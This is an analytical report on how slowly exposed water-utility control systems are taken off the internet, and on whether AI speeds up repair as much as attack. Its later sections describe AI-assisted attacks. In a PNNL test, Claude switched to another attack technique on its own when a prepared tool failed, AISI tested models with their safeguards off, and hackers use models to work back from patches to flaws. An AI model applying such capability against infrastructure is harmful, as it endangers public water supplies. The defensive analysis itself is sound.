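Defenders can reduce the number of reachable installations without knowing who might attack them or with what tools. Somebody has to find each exposed device, identify its owner, reach a person with the authority to act, change the connection and confirm that the change worked. Scanners have made finding devices quick. In the few public records of the whole process, the time for exposure to halve ranges from about a month to a projected 18 years.

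### From discovery to removal

In June 2025, an EPA scan for vulnerable devices found old control systems exposed to the internet at four public water systems in Colorado. EPA told the state's drinking-water regulator, whose field staff immediately contacted the four utilities. According to the Colorado Water Quality Control Division's *Coordination with Public Water Systems on SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2025), the utilities quickly removed the exposure, and no attacks resulted from it.

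It probably helped that the warning came from a regulator the utilities already dealt with. A security researcher who finds the same equipment has to call as a stranger, and can sound like a scammer when warning that the pumps are open to the internet. The Colorado regulator also describes a common belief that hackers would not bother with equipment this old, some of which dates from the 1990s. An owner who believes that can know about a connection for years and see no reason to remove it.

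The last two steps can be slow even when the owner is willing. An owner who no longer needs a connection can unplug the modem, but one who relies on it has to put a secure gateway in front of the controller, which may mean waiting for the integrator. Confirming the change is also difficult, because a device that stops answering a scanner may have been taken offline, have a new address, or just have a bad link that day.

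### The notification gap

Identifying the owner of an exposed device is especially hard on mobile networks. Internet addresses on an organisation's own network are usually registered to the organisation, but those on a mobile network are registered to the carrier. A researcher can notify the carrier, but Censys points out that the carrier has no authority over the device's configuration, and the utility may never hear of the warning. Censys calls this the "exposure notification gap". About 70% of exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, so the gap could affect up to 94,000 hosts worldwide.

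The carrier presumably knows who pays for each connection and could forward a warning, although the bill may go to an integrator rather than the system's operator. An attacker, by contrast, can stop a pump without knowing which town it serves.

Cheek could trace only a small minority of exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States to an operator from registration records alone. Those few were disproportionately on networks registered to a municipality, so some city utilities are easier to warn than other operators. Operators outside the United States are also hard to trace. On 30 July 2026, Censys counted 4,117 exposed Siemens controllers of one model, 86% of them in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria. In each of those countries, the leading mobile carrier had the largest share of these controllers.

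### The water-facility screens

The fastest large clean-up on record involved operator screens at US water facilities. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* (2025) reports that its researchers found nearly 400 of them in October 2024, all running the same browser-based software. A login was required on 95, while 264 let any visitor watch the plant but change nothing, and 40 gave any visitor full control. The researchers first suspected a honeypot but ruled it out because the screens were on mobile and home networks, where a decoy of that size would have needed hundreds of separate subscriptions, one researcher told IT Brew (*A cybersecurity firm uncovered hundreds of exposed national water facilities*, 2025).

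Censys sent its list to EPA on 8 October, and EPA prioritized the 304 screens that were open to anyone. Nine days later, EPA confirmed fixes for 24% of the systems. By mid-November, utilities had dealt with 58% of the open screens, and by May 2025 fewer than 20 were still open. The number of open screens halved in about a month, then halved again about every two months.

The widely quoted figure of 96% comes from a March 2026 press release announcing the launch of Censys's research team (Censys, 2026). The figure for May 2025 was just over 94%. Utilities may have fixed a few more screens in between, or Censys may have used a different denominator. If 15 screens were still open, they would be about 5% of the 304 that were open at first, but just under 4% of all 399, which include 95 that had a login all along. Censys does not explain the change, but the result is excellent with either denominator.

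Some of the secured screens may still be reachable. Censys tracked how many remained open without a login, so a screen left that group if its owner disconnected it or added a login. A screen with a login is much safer, but a general scan would still count it as exposed. The number of exposed systems can therefore stay flat even while owners are securing some of them.

These screens were unusually easy to trace. Each page gave the owner's name and location, so EPA got a list of places instead of just IP addresses. One company had made all the software and could contact its customers. Censys had already reported the problem to the manufacturer and received a polite but tepid reply. The company began working urgently with utilities after EPA contacted it. Censys did not contact the utilities directly, because its earlier attempts to warn operators had made it doubt that they would respond well.

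Many of the screens probably had changing addresses, so checking only the old addresses would have made some screens look fixed when they had just moved. Censys instead searched for the software every month, later every two months, and used the page titles to identify missing screens that had reappeared at new addresses. Bare controllers on mobile networks often can't be tracked this way because they have no name or location to match.

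Most of these figures come from Censys, which scans for EPA under contract and benefits when the work is seen to succeed. But EPA sent Censys regular progress reports, which Censys checked against its own scans, so the result does not depend on one party's account. EPA's summary of its 2025 work (EPA 2026) does not mention the screens. It reports that EPA found weaknesses at 277 water systems and eliminated 350 vulnerabilities. It does not give the total number of vulnerabilities found or how long the fixes took, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with Censys's.

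### Four product lines

Removal was slower in Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026), which compares worldwide exposure of four product lines in June 2025 and March 2026. Iranian groups had attacked, or were reported to have attacked, three of them. Censys knew of no Iranian attack on the fourth, the building-management system Niagara, but included it because OpenAI had reported that the CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT about it.

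If exposure keeps falling by the same proportion in each period, the time it takes to halve is

$$T = t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(C_0/C_1)},$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the first and last counts and $t$ is the time between them, here about nine months.

| Product line | Main use | June 2025 | March 2026 | Change | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orpak SiteOmat | Fuel stations | 123 | 85 | −30.9% | About 17 months |
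| Red Lion | Operator screens and controllers | 2,639 | 2,303 | −12.7% | About 4 years |
| Tridium Niagara | Building management | 43,167 | 40,200 | −6.9% | About 7 years |
| Unitronics | Controllers and operator screens | 1,697 | 1,649 | −2.8% | About 18 years |

The halving times are only illustrative because the rates have not been steady. Exposure of every line except SiteOmat rose in the first half of 2025. Niagara exposure rose from 43,000 to over 62,000 in September 2025 before dropping back, and Censys could not explain why. The 35% fall in the six months after that peak would give a halving time of about 10 months instead of 7 years. The fastest rate in the table is based on only 38 fuel-station systems, so one or two fuel companies could account for the whole fall.

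The counts also combine removals with new connections. Unitronics exposure fell by 48, which could mean that owners removed 48 devices and nobody connected any, or that owners removed 548 while others connected 500. In the second case, existing owners would be fixing their systems fairly quickly, and the problem would be integrators who kept installing new devices exposed to the internet. Distinguishing these cases requires tracking individual devices, as Censys did with the water-facility screens.

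Changes in Unitronics exposure also varied widely by country. Exposure fell by 39% in the United States, where attackers had used these controllers to display political messages in 2023, and by 26% in the Netherlands. At the US rate, exposure would halve in about 13 months, not 18 years. But it fell by 53% on the Verizon network where Censys has often seen control systems, so much of the US decline may come from a change by one carrier or a few of its large customers.

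In Israel, Unitronics exposure fell from May 2025 until about September, a period of increased concern about Iranian attacks. It then rose again, and by March 2026 it was 12% above its June level. Censys makes no claim about the cause. Owners may have disconnected equipment while they felt threatened and reconnected it later for convenience. If so, a count taken in September would have included temporary disconnections as remediation.

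The longest series covers Rockwell controllers. Forescout found 7,814 of them exposed worldwide in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026, a fall of 47% in just over six years. At that rate, exposure halves about every seven years. Rockwell told customers several times during those years not to connect controllers directly to the internet. Some of the decline must also come from utilities and other owners retiring old equipment, which they did not necessarily do because of exposure.

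### Did US owners disconnect their controllers in 2026?

Exposure of Rockwell controllers in the United States appeared to fall much faster in 2026. Censys counted 3,891 US hosts on 7 April, when federal agencies issued their advisory about Iranian attacks, and 2,945 on 30 July, a fall of 24% in under four months. At the rate of one halving every seven years, the count would have fallen by only about 3% in that time, or some 120 hosts.

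The timing suggests that some owners acted on the advisory. Exposure of the same controllers fell by only 9% outside the United States, from 1,328 to 1,203 hosts, whereas a change in how Censys scans would probably have affected other countries about as much as the United States. But US controllers are more concentrated on mobile networks, where devices drop off the internet and come back, and Cheek argues that two snapshots are not enough to distinguish repair from intermittent connections.

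The attacks may have caused a small part of the fall. CISA reported on 30 July that attackers had disconnected some controllers by changing their addresses, and utilities presumably unplugged others once they noticed the attacks. Neither counts as remediation if the utility repairs the controller and reconnects it as before. But there are too few known victims to explain most of the 946 missing hosts.

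The first count after the attacks shows no rapid clean-up. Forescout found 4,407 exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide on 3 August, 6% more than at the June low. Its US count was about 100 lower than Censys's four days earlier, but Forescout used Shodan's data, so the difference doesn't measure remediation. A week was also too short for a small utility to find its modem, call its integrator and arrange a replacement connection.

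There seems to be no public count of the same controllers from the autumn. A 30 November article by Udinmwen still describes hundreds of water controllers as open to the internet, which makes a complete clean-up very unlikely but doesn't show whether the number is rising or falling. The best explanation for the spring decline is probably a mixture of repair and unreliable links, in unknown proportions. Tracking controllers by serial number for several months would resolve most of this uncertainty, since a controller with a bad link eventually comes back online.

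### What slows repair

According to Udinmwen's article on research by the security company Securin, 42% of flaws in water equipment have no fix. Rockwell Automation (2026) lists four product series that attackers reportedly targeted in July, two more than the FBI and EPA had named. As of 18 September, Rockwell still marked the problem as not corrected, with only a workaround available. One of the four series has been out of production since April 2022, so Forescout expects no more patches for it.

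For exposed systems, though, missing patches are less of an obstacle than the 42% suggests. The July attacks did not depend on a missing patch, and an owner can take an unpatched controller off the internet as easily as a patched one. A missing patch matters more when the owner needs to keep a remote connection or an intruder has already reached the network behind the gateway. The owner may then have to replace the controller, which costs far more than an update.

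Undocumented modems are a more direct obstacle, since owners cannot remove connections they don't know about. Cheek is moderately confident that a substantial share of the exposed Rockwell equipment is missing from operators' inventories.

Records are poor for remote-access services as well as modems. In the cities attacked in July, Forescout found remote-access services whose names referred to water or utilities and whose owners had apparently abandoned them for months or years. One server had shown only its default page since April 2019. Other services of the same kind were in good order, so these cities could maintain the systems they remembered.

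Small utilities also have little money for this work. In a survey of the water sector by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, nearly 30% of organisations put at most a tenth of their cybersecurity budget into control systems. The respondents were probably better off than a town with two water employees, since they had a cybersecurity budget and time to answer a survey. According to the same survey, water utilities are more exposed through their office networks than directly through control systems, so spending most of the budget on office IT can be reasonable.

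No US agency has full authority over the problem either. EPA is responsible for the water sector's cybersecurity but lacks the legal powers to carry out the job, according to the *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. The office has reason to stress the gap because it is promoting the bill, which would provide those powers. In February, EPA said it was doing "everything within its authority", which is consistent with the summary's claim. The clean-up of the water-facility screens succeeded without new powers, but it required an agency to make several hundred requests.

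### Guidance, free help and regulation

CISA published guidance on reducing exposure on 21 August 2026, after the July attacks. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA wants organisations to check how their networks look from the outside, using public search engines or CISA's scanning service, and to keep doing so. CISA also wants them to remove remote access they don't need and route the rest through a secure gateway with strong authentication. It stresses that organisations can keep the remote access they need. This is sensible, because a utility that must choose between security and checking its pumps after hours may well leave the pumps exposed.

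Following this advice may not uncover a forgotten modem, because the modem's address belongs to the carrier. Cheek suggests that utilities ask every integrator and vendor which cellular devices they have installed. This takes a few phone calls and no security staff, but it works only if the contractors kept better records than the utilities did.

Rural utilities can also get help from the Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, launched in August. It pays security companies to give utilities free intrusion detection and advice. By 20 November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The number of states is a poor measure of progress because it could mean as few as 26 utilities. Intrusion detection may shorten an attack, but it doesn't take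 an exposed controller off the internet. The advice could lead a utility to disconnect the controller.

EPA also offers free assessments and technical help. In August 2025, it announced over $9 million in grants for midsize and large water systems, but the grants also covered protection against extreme weather. Many of the smallest utilities would need somebody to do the work for them. Colorado's regulator and the maker of the water-facility software came closer to providing that help than any grant or guidance document did.

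Europe has gone further with regulation, but it is hard to say how much difference this has made. European exposure has fallen by about 9% since 2024, mostly in three countries, and Censys stops short of attributing the fall to the NIS2 directive. Even if NIS2 caused the whole fall, exposure would take more than ten years to halve at that pace.

A better test would compare member countries, since each has to write the directive into its own law. If exposure fell soon after each country began enforcing its law, and fell more in the industries the law covers than in those it leaves out, regulation would be the most likely explanation. Scans show when and in which country a system was exposed, but for most controllers on a mobile network they don't show the industry, because they don't identify the owner, which is also why nobody can warn the owner.

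## AI in defence: whether remediation speeds up as much as attack

AI has made it much faster to find software flaws and, for some companies, to fix them. But an owner can end a control system's internet exposure without new code, by unplugging a modem. Most of the published evidence on AI in defence therefore concerns work that an exposed lift station may not need, and hardly any concerns the remediation steps that took owners months or years.

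### Finding devices and their owners

Scanners already probe the whole internet every day, so AI can save little time on scanning. It could help more inside a utility, by searching old invoices and contractors' emails for modems that nobody recorded. There seems to be no public test of this, and the search would fail where the integrator pays the modem's bill and the utility has no paperwork.

AI is also of limited use in tracing owners from outside. A model can read the place names on an operator's screen, but people did this by hand for the nearly 400 water-facility screens. For a bare controller on a mobile network, a more capable model doesn't give anyone access to the carrier's billing records. The carrier itself could use AI to match warnings to customers, if it agreed to forward them. There appear to be no public figures on whether AI has shortened this step.

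### Ranking the risks

A company with access to a strong model still has to decide which problems to fix first, as Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026).

The best data on how well AI does this come from Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in those projects as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.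 A team working down the list would therefore spend more than a third of its checks on false or less urgent findings. Using the list is probably still much quicker than starting without one, but Anthropic did not time how long a search without it would take.

These ratings describe flaws in code. The order in which a town should secure its controllers also depends on facts about the water supply that the operator would have to give the model. A model would save more time for a regulator with a list of thousands of exposed devices than for a town that has four and can rank them quickly itself.

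### Writing and testing fixes

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but repair was much slower, at least in open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, so it may rise as slower patches are completed. The 14% may understate the pace of repair, because many reports were recent and some maintainers patch without announcing it. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

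Repair went faster when companies fixed their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Both figures count finished repairs, which most announcements don't report. But they come from Anthropic, which sells the models, and they don't show how long the same repairs would have taken without AI.

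Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is "not quite as good at creating patches" as at exploiting flaws. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the remark but gives no measurements to support it. Anthropic instead attributes the difficulty to the need for people to check each flaw and review each patch. Both may be right, but a better model would fix the problem Cappos describes and could worsen the one Anthropic describes by giving maintainers even more to review.

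Controllers are harder to patch quickly than open-source software because the manufacturer writes the patch, the utility tests it, and a contractor may have to install it. When Dragos joined Glasswing, it noted that most AI-assisted discovery of flaws had been built and tested on IT systems. The Glasswing figures may not apply to industrial products at all.

### Simulated attacks on a water plant

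Defenders also look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried to speed this up with Claude. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the method, adversary emulation, in which testers imitate a known attacker, see where the defences fail to stop or detect the attack, make changes, and repeat the attack. The target was a detailed water treatment plant simulation that PNNL operates for CISA. The researchers built software that let Claude turn plain-language instructions into a chain of actions, using tools they had prepared.

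PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack with Claude Sonnet 4 took three hours instead of "multiple weeks". If that means two or three working weeks, the reconstruction was roughly 27 to 40 times faster. Anthropic doesn't describe timing a human team on the same task, and the three hours presumably exclude building the software. But Claude Sonnet 4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do better.

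The study did not measure repair. Anthropic does not report that PNNL fixed any weakness or repeated the test after changing the defences, so the saving applies only to preparing and carrying out the test. A second run would be the valuable part for a utility because it could confirm that a repair had worked, but a small town has no simulated copy of its plant to run it on. The result also measures attack. When one of the prepared tools failed, Claude switched to another known technique without instructions, which would help a real attacker as much as a tester.

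### Why plants patch slowly

Updating a controller usually means restarting it, and during the restart nothing runs the pump automatically. A town with a full water tower can do without the pump for a few hours, but a sewage lift station that stops may overflow. If the controller fails to restart, somebody has to restore the old program, and in a small town that person may work for an outside integrator. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, notes that operators often can't take such systems offline, so known flaws can stay unpatched for years.

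Writing patches faster saves little time at a plant that can install them only during a yearly maintenance stop. If the manufacturer takes eight weeks to write and test a patch, and the patch then waits an average of 26 weeks for the next stop, the total is 34 weeks. If AI cuts the manufacturer's eight weeks to two, the total falls by only 18%, to 28 weeks. The wait may also become more dangerous, because a published patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google has reported that hackers use language models to work backwards from patches to find these flaws.

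A plant could shorten the wait by stopping sooner, but hurried patching can itself cause outages. An internal NSA network for classified information went down on 17 November 2026, during what the agency called scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find those flaws. Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention other limited outages from the same patching work.

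The other outages that month are weaker evidence. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but it didn't say what the fix was for, and it said AI was not the cause. The government and the companies found no sign that the incidents were linked.

None of these systems ran a pump, but a failed update at a small utility could have much the same effect as the July attack, stopping the pump and forcing a crew to go out and run it by hand. Suppose one update in 100 stops the controller, and a stoppage does the same harm whether an update or an attacker causes it. If attackers have less than a 1% chance of using the flaw before the next planned stop, the utility does better to wait until then to patch. Disconnecting a modem is usually safer than patching, since the controller keeps running its stored program. The exception is a controller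 that gets its readings over that modem.

### Who gets early access

Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026 with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The first round went mainly to large technology and finance companies. Four people familiar with the discussions told Nextgov/FCW that OT companies were frustrated by their exclusion. American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, was among the organisations that raised Mythos with the White House's cyber office.

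In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power and water. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Braham, Minnesota, which has 1,700 residents, could never qualify on that basis, but it can still benefit if a supplier fixes a product the town uses. Many of the new partners are suppliers, including Hitachi, which makes industrial equipment.

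On 8 October, Anthropic introduced its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies models, engineers and threat research to companies that already protect industrial control systems. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, lists 11 founding partners, including Dragos, Booz Allen and Rockwell Automation. Rockwell may be the most important partner because it made the controllers that attackers disrupted in July. Sabin found it unclear how the partners will test fixes without interrupting service, or who will pay for the computing.

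Anthropic is fairly modest about the programme. It wrote that "Critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also concedes that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The figure for its help to US states is hard to interpret. Constantin reports that Anthropic gave models and support to more than half of the states, Johnson reports that it offered this help, and neither says how many utilities used any.

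OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out a scheme that gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. It also offers $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and infrastructure, a condition few small utilities could meet. In September, OpenAI aimed more directly at small utilities with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water systems, electric grids and other organisations short of money. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The credit can pay for a model to review a configuration, but not for a secure gateway or a day of the integrator's time.

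OpenAI also offered up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help to states and utilities affected by the recent water attacks. It says teams used this support to review code and system configurations, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. This is the closest thing to a public account of AI-assisted repair at water utilities, but OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities or fixes were involved, how long the fixes took, or whether anyone removed a controller from the internet.

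Small utilities are more likely to get these models through another organisation than through their own accounts. OpenAI lists more than 35 partner products and services that include its cyber models. It is also training state, local and water-system defenders in a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves thousands of public bodies. The training could help a lot, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many operators also need more people who understand the physical systems.

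The US government's main research effort is at an earlier stage. In December 2025, NIST put $20 million into two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure. Both are operated by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. MITRE (2025) says the infrastructure centre will work on detecting threats in real time, automating responses and predicting failures. By August 2026, NIST was describing a two-year sprint to build AI agents for "ultra-high-speed" detection and remediation, with water treatment among the systems to protect. Neither organisation gives results. NIST seems to use "remediation" to mean responding to an attack in progress, not taking exposed controllers off the internet beforehand.

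An executive order of 2 June also directed federal agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global. But the administration had already cut CISA's funding and staff, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). CISA runs the free scanning service and sends out many of the warnings, so the cuts may slow the part of remediation that most depends on people.

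Early access is worth most if defenders use it before attackers get similar models. Anthropic had expected other AI companies to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within about a month, completing AISI's simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. OpenAI restricted the riskiest uses of GPT-5.5, so attackers did not immediately gain the same ability. Even so, a lead of a few months may end before a plant that shuts down once a year can install fixes.

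### Attack and repair compared

| Side | What AI speeds up | Evidence | Remaining human or physical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Taking over an office network | Measured: median of 15.4 hours in AISI's simulation | Reaching and understanding the control equipment |
| Attack | Operating unfamiliar control equipment | Timed in Booz Allen's laboratory, no success rate | Knowing what would cause lasting damage |
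| Attack | Writing programs to attack known controllers | Statement by US agencies, no timings | Choosing targets |
| Defence | Finding software flaws | Counted: over 10,000 serious flaws in about a month | Confirming that they are real |
| Defence | Writing patches | Counted, with no comparison without AI | Review, testing and a planned stop |
| Defence | Testing defences with simulated attacks | PNNL's estimate: three hours instead of weeks | Changing the plant |
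| Defence | Tracing owners | No public data | Carriers or integrators sharing their records |
| Defence | Disconnecting or securing equipment | No public data on time saved | Approval, money and often a site visit |

The attack timings come from simulations and a laboratory, while the counts of flaws and patches come from real software. The attack timings may therefore overstate AI's real-world performance more than the counts do. Zorz notes, for example, that AISI tested models with their safeguards switched off.

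### Which side gains more

Defenders have some advantages that AI doesn't change. They own the equipment, so they can read its settings and ask its operators what it does. Disconnecting it from the internet needs no new software and stops direct attacks over the internet whichever model the attacker has, including models not yet released. AI could add to these advantages by helping manufacturers repair their products, since one repair helps every town that installs the update. Anthropic hopes that developers will eventually catch most flaws before release, giving defenders a permanent advantage. Control systems would benefit late, since a controller installed this year may still be running in the 2040s.

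Attackers need no permission, site visit or approved budget, and after a failure they can try the next town. Kauffman reports in *CISA executive warns OT sector* that Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, warned that attackers can now scale up in ways OT defenders aren't used to. An hour that AI saves an attacker shortens the attack by an hour, but an hour saved on a patch may make no difference if the patch has to wait for a planned shutdown.

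For plants behind an office network, AI seems to help attackers more than defenders at present, because it speeds up the slow part of an attack but not the slow part of the repair. The balance is less clear for the unprotected lift station, where attackers were already fast without any reported use of AI and the repair is mostly phone calls and site visits. AI could still bring in more attackers.

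A simple model shows how much the relative speed matters. Let $\alpha$ be the monthly rate at which attackers hit a given exposed installation, and $\rho$ the monthly rate at which its owner removes the exposure. If both rates are constant, the chance that the attack comes first is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\rho}.$$

We use $\alpha = 0.053$, from the earlier illustration of 100 attacks a month on 1,900 installations, although this is probably too high for an ordinary month.

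| Time for exposure to halve | Chance of attack first | If AI triples only the attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 7% | 19% |
| Seven years | 87% | 95% |

If AI tripled the rates of both attack and remediation, the chances would stay at 7% and 87%, though the attacks would come sooner. Owners who are slow to remediate, such as those with Rockwell controllers, would therefore have to speed up by more than attackers do to lower their risk. Worldwide exposure of Rockwell controllers has been halving about every seven years, and it would have to halve about every six weeks to bring the 87% down to 10%. Utilities secured the open water-facility screens at roughly that pace after EPA and the software's maker contacted them, and nobody has reported that they needed AI to do it.
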